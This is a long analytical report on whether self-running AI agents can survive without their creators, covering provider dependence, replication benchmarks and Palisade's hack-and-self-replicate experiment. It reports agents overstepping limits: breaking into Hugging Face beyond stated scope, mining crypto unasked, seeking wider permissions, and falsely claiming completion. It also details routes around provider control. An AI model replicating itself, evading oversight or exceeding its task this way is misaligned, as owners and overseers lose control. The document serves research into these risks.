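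An agent that falls back on an open-weight model can call it through an API or run it on rented chips. If it uses an API, it still has a provider, but any company with suitable hardware can offer the same model, so the agent may be able to switch if one company refuses to serve it. If it runs the weights itself, it has no model provider, but it depends on whoever rents out the chips. It has also become a case of weight replication, with the expense that involves. The people who concentrated on weights were therefore partly right, because the surest way to escape a provider is to have a copy of a model. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, points to decentralised computing networks as another source of inference that no single company controls.

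How soon an agent could rely on an open-weight model depends on how far such models trail closed ones. In the discussion of *Personality Self-Replicators*, the commenter who expected leading models to refuse harmful self-maintenance thought that open-weight models would match the closed models of the time in six to nine months. People could then remove their safeguards. In February 2026, Edwards thought it might take a year or two before hobbyists could run an agent on their own hardware as capable as one using Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model. The estimates are for different things, because an open-weight model may still need a data centre to run.

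A steady gap also matters more for some harms than for others. Suppose open-weight models trail closed ones by eight months. If closed models become good enough to run a certain kind of scam unattended, their providers can withhold that ability for eight months. After that, an open-weight model can run the same scam, and nobody can recall it. But an agent limited to open-weight models will always be eight months behind the models that banks and security firms can buy, which will continue to hold it back wherever it has to outwit a defender who uses a current model.

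Providers also might not be able to identify the agents they wanted to stop. eggsyntax observed that providers together handle tens of trillions of tokens a day, and doubted that any feature would reliably distinguish these agents. If the daily total were 20 trillion tokens, an agent using 10 million would account for one part in two million. Software can search large volumes of traffic, but it would be harder to tell these agents from the many that have owners, because those also rent servers and copy files to them as part of their normal work.

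Qu and colleagues conclude that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", since an agent can spread its operations over several providers and countries. They also expect account suspensions to encourage developers to build agents that rely less on any one platform. Companies plausibly can't prevent every such agent, but the few that survive could still be weak if they do so by staying small. Qu and colleagues answer that rare systems can still do disproportionate harm, and cite early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) as precedents. People launched and ran most of those, so the precedents are uncertain evidence of what an agent could do alone.

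### What each side would have to show

Supporters of the dependence argument need evidence that providers use their power to cut agents off. A provider would have to distinguish an agent with nobody in charge from the many that have owners, and close its account before it arranged another. Other providers would also have to refuse it. The argument further requires either that open-weight models remain poor at running unattended or that the companies serving them check their customers. A more modest claim, that agents on older models will do limited damage, requires only that defenders have better models and use them.

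People who think that dependence on a provider offers little protection need to show that an agent can survive losing its provider. eggsyntax proposed testing whether an agent can open and fund an account with a host and keep itself running there for perhaps a week, and measuring how often it tends to do so. In a harder test, the testers would cancel the agent's access to its model partway through the week, without warning, and nobody would help it recover. If the agent were running on another company's model the next day, the dependence argument would be much weaker. The argument would be somewhat stronger if, at the end of the week, the agent still had money and its files were still on the host, but it had no model to run on.

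## The view that people, not models, start these agents

Some people think that a person started every agent so far called self-directed. That person wrote the goal, opened the accounts and paid the bills. On this view, the person arranged the agent's independence and is answerable for what follows. A test that left an agent alone for a week would also begin with somebody installing it, giving it a goal and some money, and deciding not to intervene.

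Qu and colleagues expect independent agents soon, but they describe today's agents in much the same way. They call them "delegated programs" whose users launch them, set their goals, supply the computing power and can stop them by cancelling their credentials. Binns (2026), in *OpenClaw and Moltbook*, points out that trading firms have let algorithms place orders since the 1980s and software has regulated power grids for decades. OpenClaw can do a wider range of things, but only with the permissions and tools its owner gives it.

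In a 2026 commentary for WBUR, Joelle Renstrom distinguishes "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks for somebody, from autonomous AI, and calls actual autonomy "both a myth and a marketing ploy". Some agents already run unattended for days, so "myth" is too strong. "Marketing ploy" fits better, because several projects have advertised agents that need no human.

### Projects that promised independence

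The best known is Automaton, an open-source project that a company called Conway Research launched on 18 February 2026. Its pseudonymous founder, Sigil, announced "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", in a post quoted in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*. COAI Research's *Position* gives the project's tagline as "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to Nancy (2026), in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course*, each agent is meant to cover its own costs, rewrite its own code, and fund child agents once it has enough money. This design closely matches the self-sovereign agent that Qu and colleagues define.

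Much less is on record about what Automaton's agents did. Nancy reports that the project had over 18,000 registered agents within days, but a registration shows only that somebody signed an agent up, not that it ran for long, covered its costs or copied itself. Enthusiasts also launched a cryptocurrency named after the company. Its total value, the largest sum in the story, briefly passed $11 million before falling sharply. That money came from people betting on the idea, so it doesn't show what the agents earned.

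Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent* purports to be by "Fortune Cat", an agent that had run on Conway's service for more than 230 hours and had started 371 worker agents, none of them still running. The post gives a balance of about $7.61 but no income, and leaves out who supplied the first funds. A reader can't tell whether an agent wrote it unasked, an owner requested it, or a person made it up. According to the post, an agent's creator can see all its actions, so even if the account is true, a person could have been watching.

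Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied to Sigil the day after the launch. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reproduces the reply, which begins "Bro, this is wrong." Buterin objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs, meaning that people would see less of what the systems do and correct it less often. Buterin thought this would produce worthless content that solves nobody's problems for now, and would raise the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humanity once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. Buterin added that calling such agents sovereign made little sense while they relied on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

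The last point repeats the dependence argument. The others are about what people ought to build, and depend on the assumption that makers can choose how much distance to put between themselves and an agent. Wei Dai, a research partner at the investment firm 1kx, thought it futile to tell people what not to build. In Nancy's article, Dai recommends shaping the platforms that such agents run on. Even on Dai's account, people build both the agents and the platforms.

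Spore.fun, the earlier project in which agents reproduce and compete, shows how much an agent that nobody is supposed to control can depend on people. Its rule was that only AI may create AI. Each agent issued its own novelty cryptocurrency, reproduced if the currency's total value reached $500,000, and otherwise had to destroy itself. Hu and Rong (2025, *Spore in the Wild*) followed the project for four months and interviewed its developers. Automated traders wiped out the first generation by buying up each new currency the moment it appeared. The developers wrote a patch and then a better one, which Hu and Rong consider crucial to the survival of later generations. The developers also had a switch that could end any agent. By May 2025 only the original agent was still alive, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

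Some of what happened there did start with the agents. Two of them, Adam and Eve, ran identical code but had accumulated different memories. When a developer proposed letting the public contribute to the design of their offspring, Adam posted that it wanted no such features, while Eve welcomed them. Hu and Rong call this "emergent self-determination". But a developer put the disagreement into effect by writing a separate policy for each agent's line of descendants.

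Published accounts can also disagree about who did what. Hu and Rong write that Truth Terminal, the chatbot with a wallet, issued its own cryptocurrency. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* says the currency "was created in response to" the chatbot's posts, which suggests that somebody else made it. The phrase "AI millionaire" can therefore mean either an agent that built a fortune itself or one whose admirers built a fortune around it.

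By September 2026 some agents were looking for customers by email. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, Bronsdon (2026) describes buying an article from one that signed itself Sarah Kelly. Another agent offered to write theme music for Bronsdon's podcast, which it said it had found in a directory. If that is true, no person had to choose Bronsdon as a customer. But people had built the platform that hosted these agents and set its prices, and Sarah Kelly's article describes the agent's first income as gifts.

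### Moltbook

The biggest argument over whether people or models were acting was about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only that opened on 28 January 2026. Most of its members were OpenClaw agents. Within days they appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes a report in MIT Technology Review that called this "more puppetry than autonomy". In the same report, Cobus Greyling, who works for a company that builds agents, said people were involved at every step, from setting up an agent to prompting it and publishing its posts.

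Even the number of agents was unreliable. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million, but *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a finding by the security firm Wiz that about 17,000 human accounts ran them all, an average of about 88 agents each. NDTV reported that a security researcher, Nagli, had a single agent register 500,000 accounts. A flaw in the site also let people post as any agent, so a striking post might not have come from an agent.

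Li tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' by looking at timing. An OpenClaw agent left to itself posts on its heartbeat, which on Moltbook typically came every four hours or more, while a person can prompt it at any moment. For each agent, Li took the gaps between its posts and calculated the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

An agent that posts at regular intervals has a CoV near 0. Li treated a value below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and a value above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, 54.8% scored above 1, and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six of the topics that had made Moltbook famous back to their earliest posts. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four led to accounts with signs of human involvement, one came from the site's instructions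 to agents, and one was mixed.

Li was able to check the method after a security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's login, so that owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. If irregular posting means that a person is paying close attention, the irregular agents should have come back first, and they did. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site came back, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

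The results are good evidence against the idea that Moltbook's famous posts came from agents acting alone, but less good as a count of autonomous agents. Timing had no significant association with promotional language in the posts, or with the characteristics of the owners' accounts, so most of the support for the method comes from the shutdown. One long gap can also mislead it. Take an agent that posts every four hours, and suppose its 21 gaps include one of 44 hours:

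mean = (20 × 4 + 44) ÷ 21 ≈ 5.9 hours

standard deviation ≈ 8.5 hours

CoV ≈ 8.5 ÷ 5.9 ≈ 1.4

Unless the calculation leaves out the shutdown, this perfectly regular agent counts as human-influenced.

A low CoV doesn't show that an agent had ideas of its own either. An owner can write "argue that machines are conscious" into the agent's files once, and the agent will post about it at regular intervals for weeks. Binns's explanation for posts that nobody requested is that models learned from vast numbers of forums and comment threads, so an agent told to take part in a forum writes what forum members write. Such a post is spontaneous in that no person asked for it, but it is poor evidence that the agent has a purpose it would pursue elsewhere.

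### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Moltbook's agents mostly talked, but the argument became more serious after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems and headlines described them as rogue. *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay by Eryk Salvaggio in Cybernetic Forests, attributes the break-in to decisions that people made. OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack. It had also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, given the agents no way to quit, and left them an indirect route to the internet.

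Salvaggio also objects to describing the 1,200 agents as conspiring, because they were largely one model run many times and would be expected to produce similar outputs. Salvaggio concedes that "Nobody sat at a computer" and ordered the hack, but argues that the word "rogue" makes the event seem to come from nowhere and leaves out the people who designed the test and failed to monitor it.

This is a persuasive account of how the agents came to be in that position, though Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes the safeguards as loosened rather than switched off. It explains less well why the agents acted as they did. Salvaggio quotes one agent as writing that attacking outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope", and then that it should continue because its peers were doing it. The agent then went past the limit it had stated.

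Two experts who spoke to Scientific American disagreed about whether the agent had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said that it had not: "It was asked to do something, and it did it", although it had cheated to get there. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought that "rogue" was accurate if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals. He thought that the agent was plainly not supposed to hack another company to complete the task.

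Neither Woodward nor Hobbhahn suggests that the agent had turned against anyone. A builder told to finish a house quickly might steal timber from next door without any ill will toward the client, who ordered the house but not the theft. Woodward's description covers the order to build, and Hobbhahn's covers the theft. Hobbhahn's sense is more useful for agents that run themselves, because an agent can keep running against its owner's wishes just by pursuing the goal the owner gave it.

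### When the responsible person is not in control

People who worry about self-running agents can accept nearly all of this, but they reply that finding the person responsible for an agent doesn't stop it. Qu and colleagues make this point in reply to people who expect legal liability to deter such projects. Liability works when the authorities can identify an owner who is still able to act, but an owner may lose interest, lose the password or die. Other owners may not want to stop, and a developer who takes no share of an agent's earnings is hard to trace.

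Legal liability is also unclear once agents create other agents. Courts currently look to developers and operators, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability case proceed against the makers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. In *Web 4.0 and the Accountability Vacuum*, Tews and Kolpakov (2026) ask who would be liable if one of Automaton's agents started, funded and released a second agent, and they find no statute that settles this. Qu and colleagues consider letting courts sue such an agent and freeze its wallet, as they can with a company. They warn that full legal personhood could shield whoever launched the agent, so they would also keep the people who enabled or profited from it liable.

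Another reply is that an agent with a narrow task may take steps nobody asked for. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that an agent being trained by a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba tried to mine cryptocurrency "without any explicit instruction" and set off the team's security alarms. Tews and Kolpakov describe a milder case, in which an OpenClaw agent obtained a phone number and called its owner at six in the morning to ask for wider permissions. Qu and colleagues expect financial incentives to make such behaviour more likely, because an agent told only to maximise revenue may find that spam or fraud pays better than honest work and drift towards it.

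In both cases, people had started the agent and could still stop it, so neither is an example of an agent that started itself. The cases do count against the claim that nothing happens without human direction, because they show that a person can keep control of an agent without choosing its actions.

### What would count as self-started

An agent's own claim to be independent is weak evidence, since its owner can tell it to say so. Better evidence would be records from before the launch onward that show who wrote the first version of the agent's files, whose account rented the host, where the first money came from and when a person last sent an instruction.

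A copy doesn't count as self-started merely because another agent made it. If an owner wrote "copy yourself when you can afford to", the copy carries out the owner's wishes as much as the original does. To show that a copy was self-started, an investigator would have to rule out such an instruction in the parent's prompts and files, in any add-ons it had installed, and in the guidance of the sites it visited. Site guidance is easy to overlook, and on Moltbook it accounted for one of Li's six famous topics.

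Launch records don't show whether an agent still depends on the person who started it. Testing that requires cancelling, without warning, every account and payment the owner supplies, which is a broader version of the cancellation that would test the dependence argument. A delegated program would stop at once. Moltbook's breach was a small, accidental version of this test, because it cancelled every login and people had to restore them. About three-quarters of the agents that Li had classed as autonomous then disappeared from the data.

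Investigators could seldom get such records today. In the laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues, every agent had a known owner, so the researchers could usually establish who had asked for what. Shapira and colleagues note that the US standards agency NIST made agent identity and authorisation priorities for new standards in February 2026. Without such standards, the evidence about an agent found running on a rented server is scattered among the hosting company, the model provider and whoever paid the first bill.

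## Can models build and run their own harness?

An agent can keep running without the person who started it only if its harness keeps working without that person's help. The case for self-running agents therefore assumes that current models can build and maintain a harness. To do so, a model must be able to write a working harness, install it on a new machine, repair it when it fails, and improve it. A model could have some of these abilities without the others.

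Writing a harness is the skill a self-running agent needs least. OpenClaw and other harnesses are free to download, so an agent that copies itself only has to install one. Repairing a harness matters more the longer the agent runs, and researchers have measured this skill the least.

### Writing a harness from scratch

In *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave each of 11 agents six hours to write a harness for programming work. The agents had no internet connection and could use only Python's standard library, so they had to write the whole harness themselves. The researchers supplied a model API for testing, with a limit of five million chat tokens. Each agent had to decide how its harness would prompt the model, carry out tool calls, manage the context window, recover from errors and determine when to stop.

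The researchers then ran each finished harness with three models on five programming tasks, for 15 runs per harness. Three tasks involved writing fast code for graphics chips, and two involved fixing a bug in a large open-source program. For comparison, they ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, on the same tasks with the same models.

Ten of the 11 agents produced a harness that scored above zero. Only Claude Opus 5.5's harness beat Claude Code, by 0.468 to 0.438. The next best, by an agent using Kimi K3, scored 0.421, and the other eight scored between 0.076 and 0.348.

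Opus 5.5's harness won narrowly. It succeeded in three of the six bug-fixing runs, against two for Claude Code, but did somewhat worse on the graphics-chip tasks. Each bug fix adds 1/15, or about 0.067, to the score. With one fewer fix, it would have scored about 0.401 and lost.

But a harness can be useful without matching Claude Code. An agent using the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote one that scored 0.285, about two-thirds of Claude Code's score, with 14 cents' worth of API calls.

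Software that runs a model is harder to write. In another of the benchmark's tasks, the same 11 agents had 12 hours to build a program that serves a model with 320 billion weights, and six scored zero. Running a model is easier in practice than this result suggests, because an agent outside the test could download such a program, and an agent that only uses models through remote APIs doesn't need one.

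All 11 agents ran inside a harness that people had written, either Claude Code or Codex. The researchers could hardly have avoided this, since a model without a harness cannot save a file. The starting harness may also affect the one that an agent writes. The harness Kimi K3 wrote while working in Claude Code scored 0.421, compared with 0.256 for the one it wrote in Codex. DeepSeek's model did better in Codex, scoring 0.285 against 0.076 in Claude Code. Each score comes from a single submission, so some of the difference may be luck.

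The new harnesses could also work badly when the model inside them changed. With GLM 5.3 as the model, DeepSeek's harness scored 0.094 and one by GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.435. With MiniMax M3, DeepSeek's scored 0.366 and GPT-6.1 Sol's scored only 0.072, mainly because GPT-6.1 Sol's harness accepted the model's false claims to have finished. So although an agent can change provider by changing a setting, as described earlier, a harness it wrote around one model may work badly with the next. A widely used harness such as OpenClaw, which people run with many models, probably handles a change of model better.

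### RepliBench

UK AISI designed RepliBench to measure, among other things, whether an AI system can install a copy of itself on a new machine. The institute worked backward from an AI system copying itself across the internet to the abilities this would require. It identified four areas and wrote 20 evaluations to cover them, each a family of related tasks. UK AISI's summary gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in the text and 86 in a caption.

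| Area | What the tasks test | What an API-only agent still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Getting a model's weights out of a protected environment | Nothing |
| Replicating onto compute | Getting copies to run on new computers | Install the harness and files, but no model |
| Obtaining resources | Getting money or computing power | Pay for a cheap host and for inference |
| Persistence | Keeping access to the new computers and avoiding human control | The same, and keep access to a remote model |

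An API-only agent can therefore skip all of one area and much of another. In the Recursive Replication task, for instance, an agent has to create copies that run both a model's weights and an agent program, and each copy then has to do the same. An API-only agent would need to install only the program. But it would also need to keep its access to somebody else's model, which none of the four areas covers.

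UK AISI ran the tests in a sandbox and used simulated cloud companies and payment services where it could. It reported results as pass@10, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. This is a generous measure. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

A model that succeeds 7% of the time has a pass@10 of about 52%. Allowing ten attempts is reasonable for installing software, where a failure does little harm, but less reasonable for opening an account with a company that may block an applicant after one suspicious attempt.

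In April 2025, the best of the seven models tested had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest version of nine of them. The models were good at tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as renting a machine of the right size or sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but they failed completely at a simulated identity check like those banks use.

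Models also struggled to set up agents that would keep running reliably, which matters more for the ability to run a harness. Some failures had little to do with skill. Models sometimes reported finishing a task without having taken any action, stopped early despite instructions not to, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. The scores therefore reflect these failures as well as limits in skill.

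AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave newer results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by the summer of 2025. Models were still much better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves to new machines and keeping access to them. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. It had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

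UK AISI does not appear to have published RepliBench scores for 2026 models. The 2025 successes are still evidence of what models can do, but the failures are poor evidence about models released a year or more later. UK AISI's summary also doesn't show how much of the weakness at copying came from having to install and run a model, so API-only agents may have been closer to success in 2025 than the results suggest.

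### Palisade's experiment

RepliBench tests the components of replication one at a time. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tests the main steps in a single run. The researchers work at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the dangerous abilities of AI systems. They prompted each agent to break into a named server, obtain login details, and install a full copy of a model and harness there. Nobody helped the agent after that.

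The basic test setup had two containers, one for the agent and one for the target, on a private network inside a server with graphics chips. The researchers deliberately made the targets vulnerable. Each had a single, fairly simple weakness, login details stored where an intruder could reach them, and none of the defences that a company would normally add. A copy counted as working if the model on the target answered requests, even if it did nothing else.

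| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
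| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Refusals greatly affect some of these rates. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of all its runs. Opus 4.6 rarely refused and produced one in 72% of its runs.

The Qwen models are open-weight, and they copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights were in their developers' data centres, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B from files that the researchers had left on the starting machine. The 81% figure is therefore the rate at which a Claude agent set up a Qwen agent. This is good evidence that Claude is skilled at installing models, but Claude did not replicate itself in the ordinary sense.

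Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one demonstration, they started Qwen3.6-27B with a single prompt on one of four machines, which were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Each copy broke into the next machine, installed itself there and passed on the prompt. The model made three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. In a larger series of runs in containers with Qwen3.5-122B, excluding refusals, the success rate was 9% for the second copy in a chain and 6% for the third.

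Air and colleagues tested whether agents could replicate when told to. They did not test whether agents would try to without being told. The prompt also named the target, so no agent had to search the internet for a suitable machine. The researchers thought that this search would probably be the main obstacle in practice, because few servers are reachable, poorly defended and equipped with the right chips.

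An API-only agent would not need those chips, and it could rent a host instead of breaking into one. It would also avoid transferring and running about 119 gigabytes of weights, the steps that accounted for nearly all of the older Claude models' failures. In all 37 runs that Opus 4.5 did not refuse, it gained full control of the target and found the model's files. It moved the weights to the target in 32 of those runs, started the software to run them in 26, and got an answer from the copy in 6. Opus 4 moved the weights in 8 of 36 runs, started the software in 4, and got an answer in 2.

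These results don't show that the models could have made API-only copies nearly every time. The models probably could have copied a small harness to a machine they already controlled, but Air and colleagues didn't test this. An API-only copy would also have needed a working credential for a model API, which the Qwen copies did not need.

### Repairing a harness that has stopped

A model can repair its harness only while something is still calling it. If the loop crashes, the model receives no more prompts, so it cannot request the command that would restart the loop. Something outside the loop has to restart it, such as a simple program, another agent or a person.

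Zhou and colleagues found a clear example in the harness that DeepSeek's model wrote. In two runs, the model inside the harness produced a tool call that broke off partway through. The harness added the broken call to the conversation, and the provider then rejected every later request because each one contained the same error. The model might have been able to diagnose the problem, but no request reached it. A few lines of code to remove the broken call and try again would probably have saved both runs.

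A model can more easily repair something its harness depends on while the loop itself still works, as the OpenClaw agents did when they restored their own email connection at night. But when heartbeats and scheduled jobs failed in the study by Shapira and colleagues, the researchers repaired the set-up. These two cases fairly represent the evidence, which is mostly anecdotal.

No one appears to have published an experiment in which researchers deliberately broke a running agent's harness to see whether the agent could restore it. The test would require few resources. Researchers could corrupt a file, fill the disk or install an incompatible update, then count how often the agent was working again an hour later without help. They would need to report separately the cases in which the loop stopped completely, because recovery would then depend on what the agent had prepared beforehand.

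### Improving a harness

There is better evidence that models can improve a harness that already runs. Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, describe a system in which one model revises the harness of another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a description of a task and writes a first harness for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. The resulting agent attempts the task. Sonnet 4.6 then reads a complete log of the attempt, including every prompt, reply and tool result, and writes a better harness. The paper expresses this as:

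A_(g+1) = F(A_g, τ_g, E_g, U)

Here A_g is the harness in generation g, τ_g is the log of its run, E_g is its scores and errors, and U is the task description. F is the model that revises the harness. When revisions stop helping, F can choose to retrain gpt-oss-120b instead.

| Task | First harness | Best with harness changes only | Best with retraining as well | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
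| Identifying the charge in Chinese criminal cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Writing fast code for a graphics chip (higher is faster) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data (1 is perfect) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

An agent that rents its model can rewrite its harness but usually cannot retrain the model, so the relevant results are those from changing only the harness, which are uneven. Accuracy on the legal task rose by 36.5 percentage points, and the gene-data score increased fivefold to match the previous best. The graphics-chip code barely improved and still took more than ten times as long to run as the previous best.

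Most of the changes were ordinary software engineering, such as better error handling, stricter reading of the model's answers and new tools. On the legal task, the gain came partly from giving the work to a conventional text classifier instead of the language model. A classifier of this kind is a much simpler program that learns from labelled examples. Using one is a good way to improve an agent, but it worked here because the task came with 5,332 labelled cases.

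The system is less independent than "self-improving" suggests. A separate component revises the agent that does the task, and nothing revises that component. People also chose tasks that a program could score. An agent trying to earn enough money to keep itself running could use its bank balance as a score, but the balance would change slowly and depend partly on luck, so the agent could easily keep a bad revision or discard a good one. Hebbar and colleagues warn that even with a precise score, their method can produce a system that does well on the scored task but fails when conditions change.

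### How much the harness matters

The same model's score on ARC-AGI-3 can vary widely with the harness. The benchmark consists of puzzle games with no instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached that score only with a special set-up.

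ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis of an earlier version of the model, explains how that set-up differs from ARC Prize's usual one. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The adapted harness uses OpenAI's context-management features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense a long history so that the model can continue. At its highest reasoning setting, the earlier Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 98.6% on the adapted one. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

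The adapted harness also used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved with both harnesses. For an agent that pays for its own inference, a saving of that size could matter as much as the higher score. OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July 2026 with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after enabling the same two settings, keeping the reasoning and condensing the history (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

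People designed both harnesses, so these scores are no evidence that a model could have found the improvement itself. But ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third set-up that let it run its own code, and Astra used this to extend its own tools. In a maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to deal with guards and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. It did this during the task, without a separate model to revise its work.

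How much a better harness helps also depends on the task and the date. AISI found that in late 2024 the best harnesses raised success on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, by almost 40% compared with a minimal one. The difference had shrunk by AISI's latest tests in 2025, but AISI couldn't tell whether good harnesses had become less important or the benchmark had become too easy.

The harness can greatly affect a model's performance, which is a reason for caution about failed replication tests. Air and colleagues used general-purpose harnesses and did not tune them for the task, so the success rates they measured may understate what the models can do. Harness effects also give a provider some extra leverage over an agent, because an agent that switched providers mid-task would lose its hidden reasoning and might do noticeably worse until it had rebuilt its notes.

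### How far the engineering premise holds

Current models can write a usable harness if they start inside an existing one and have a model API to test it with. There is also a strong case that they can install one, though this is partly inferred from a harder task. Opus 4.6 usually succeeded in installing a harness together with a model, on a machine that researchers had prepared. Models can improve a harness when they have a reliable score to work towards. It is still unclear whether they can restore a harness after it has stopped, which an agent running for months will eventually need to do.

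There is good evidence that models can write, install and maintain their own software during an agent's first day of operation, but much less evidence that they can still do so after a hundred days. In the tests that relied on a remote model, the researchers supplied access to it, so no agent had to open an account with a provider or keep one open.

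## Can an agent get and keep access to a model?

Outside a test, an agent has to use somebody else's account or open its own. An agent using its owner's account doesn't face the obstacles a new customer would, and it keeps its access as long as the owner pays and leaves the credential in place. Access becomes a problem when the agent loses that account or when a copy of the agent needs its own account.

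### Opening an account

To use a model API, a customer usually has to register, accept the provider's terms, add a payment method and get a key, the credential sent with every request. The provider limits how much each account can use in a given time. Current models can fill in forms, so a registration form alone won't stop all of them. Proof of identity is a stronger barrier, and OpenAI and Anthropic now ask some customers for it.

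OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a business check and an identity check, and some products require both. A business has to give its address and its legal name as it appears in official records. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number and proof that the applicant is authorized to act for the business. An individual has to photograph a physical, government-issued identity document and may also have to take a selfie. OpenAI doesn't accept photocopies, screenshots or digital identity cards.

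Anthropic has similar requirements. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says the company is introducing checks "for a few use cases", and that a customer may face one when trying to use certain capabilities or during a routine account review. Individuals need a physical photo ID and a phone with a camera. Somebody acting for an organisation also needs its legal name, address and registration number.

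An agent has no passport or face, so it cannot honestly pass such a check. A person has to pass it instead, and the provider then has that person's name. Models failed completely when UK AISI put them through a simulated identity check in 2025. Better models might do better in a simulation, but they still could not honestly pass a real check.

The companies currently require identity checks for only some of their models and features. A customer whom OpenAI does not approve can keep using whatever the account could already access. An agent that needs only an ordinary model may therefore never face an identity check.

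Identity checks could matter more for an agent that copies itself. OpenAI lets an individual verify only one account or organisation, and may block somebody who tries to verify several. If a hundred copies needed a verified account, they would have to share one or find a hundred people willing to verify accounts for them. Sharing is easier, but cancelling the shared account would stop all of them.

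The law has played a smaller part than company policy. Anthropic cites legal obligations as one reason it checks identities, but names no law that requires every customer to show a document. The US government came closer to such a requirement in June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality. A company that had to know every user's nationality would first have to identify the person, if any, behind each account.

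### Staying a customer

A provider can ask for proof of identity long after a customer opens an account. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported a change that took effect on 8 July. An Anthropic spokesperson said the change applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that providing ID would let them appeal. Human customers can usually clear up a mistaken flag this way, but one could end the access of an agent with nobody in charge, because the agent has no way to appeal.

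Providers also keep records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use its Fable 5 model, so that it can study attempts to get past the model's safeguards. It combines this with monitoring to detect and stop successful attacks. The company said the retention rule had "real costs" because customers disliked it.

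Thirty days of records would help an investigator who already suspected an account. They would be less useful for identifying suspicious accounts in the first place, because Anthropic designed this monitoring to catch misuse such as hacking. An agent that wrote product descriptions would show few signs of such misuse, whether or not a person controlled it.

### Stolen keys

Some people steal access to models. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used it for three weeks. They spent about $600,000 in credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

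The attackers were using, on average, about $28,600 worth of inference a day:

$600,000 ÷ 21 days ≈ $28,600 a day

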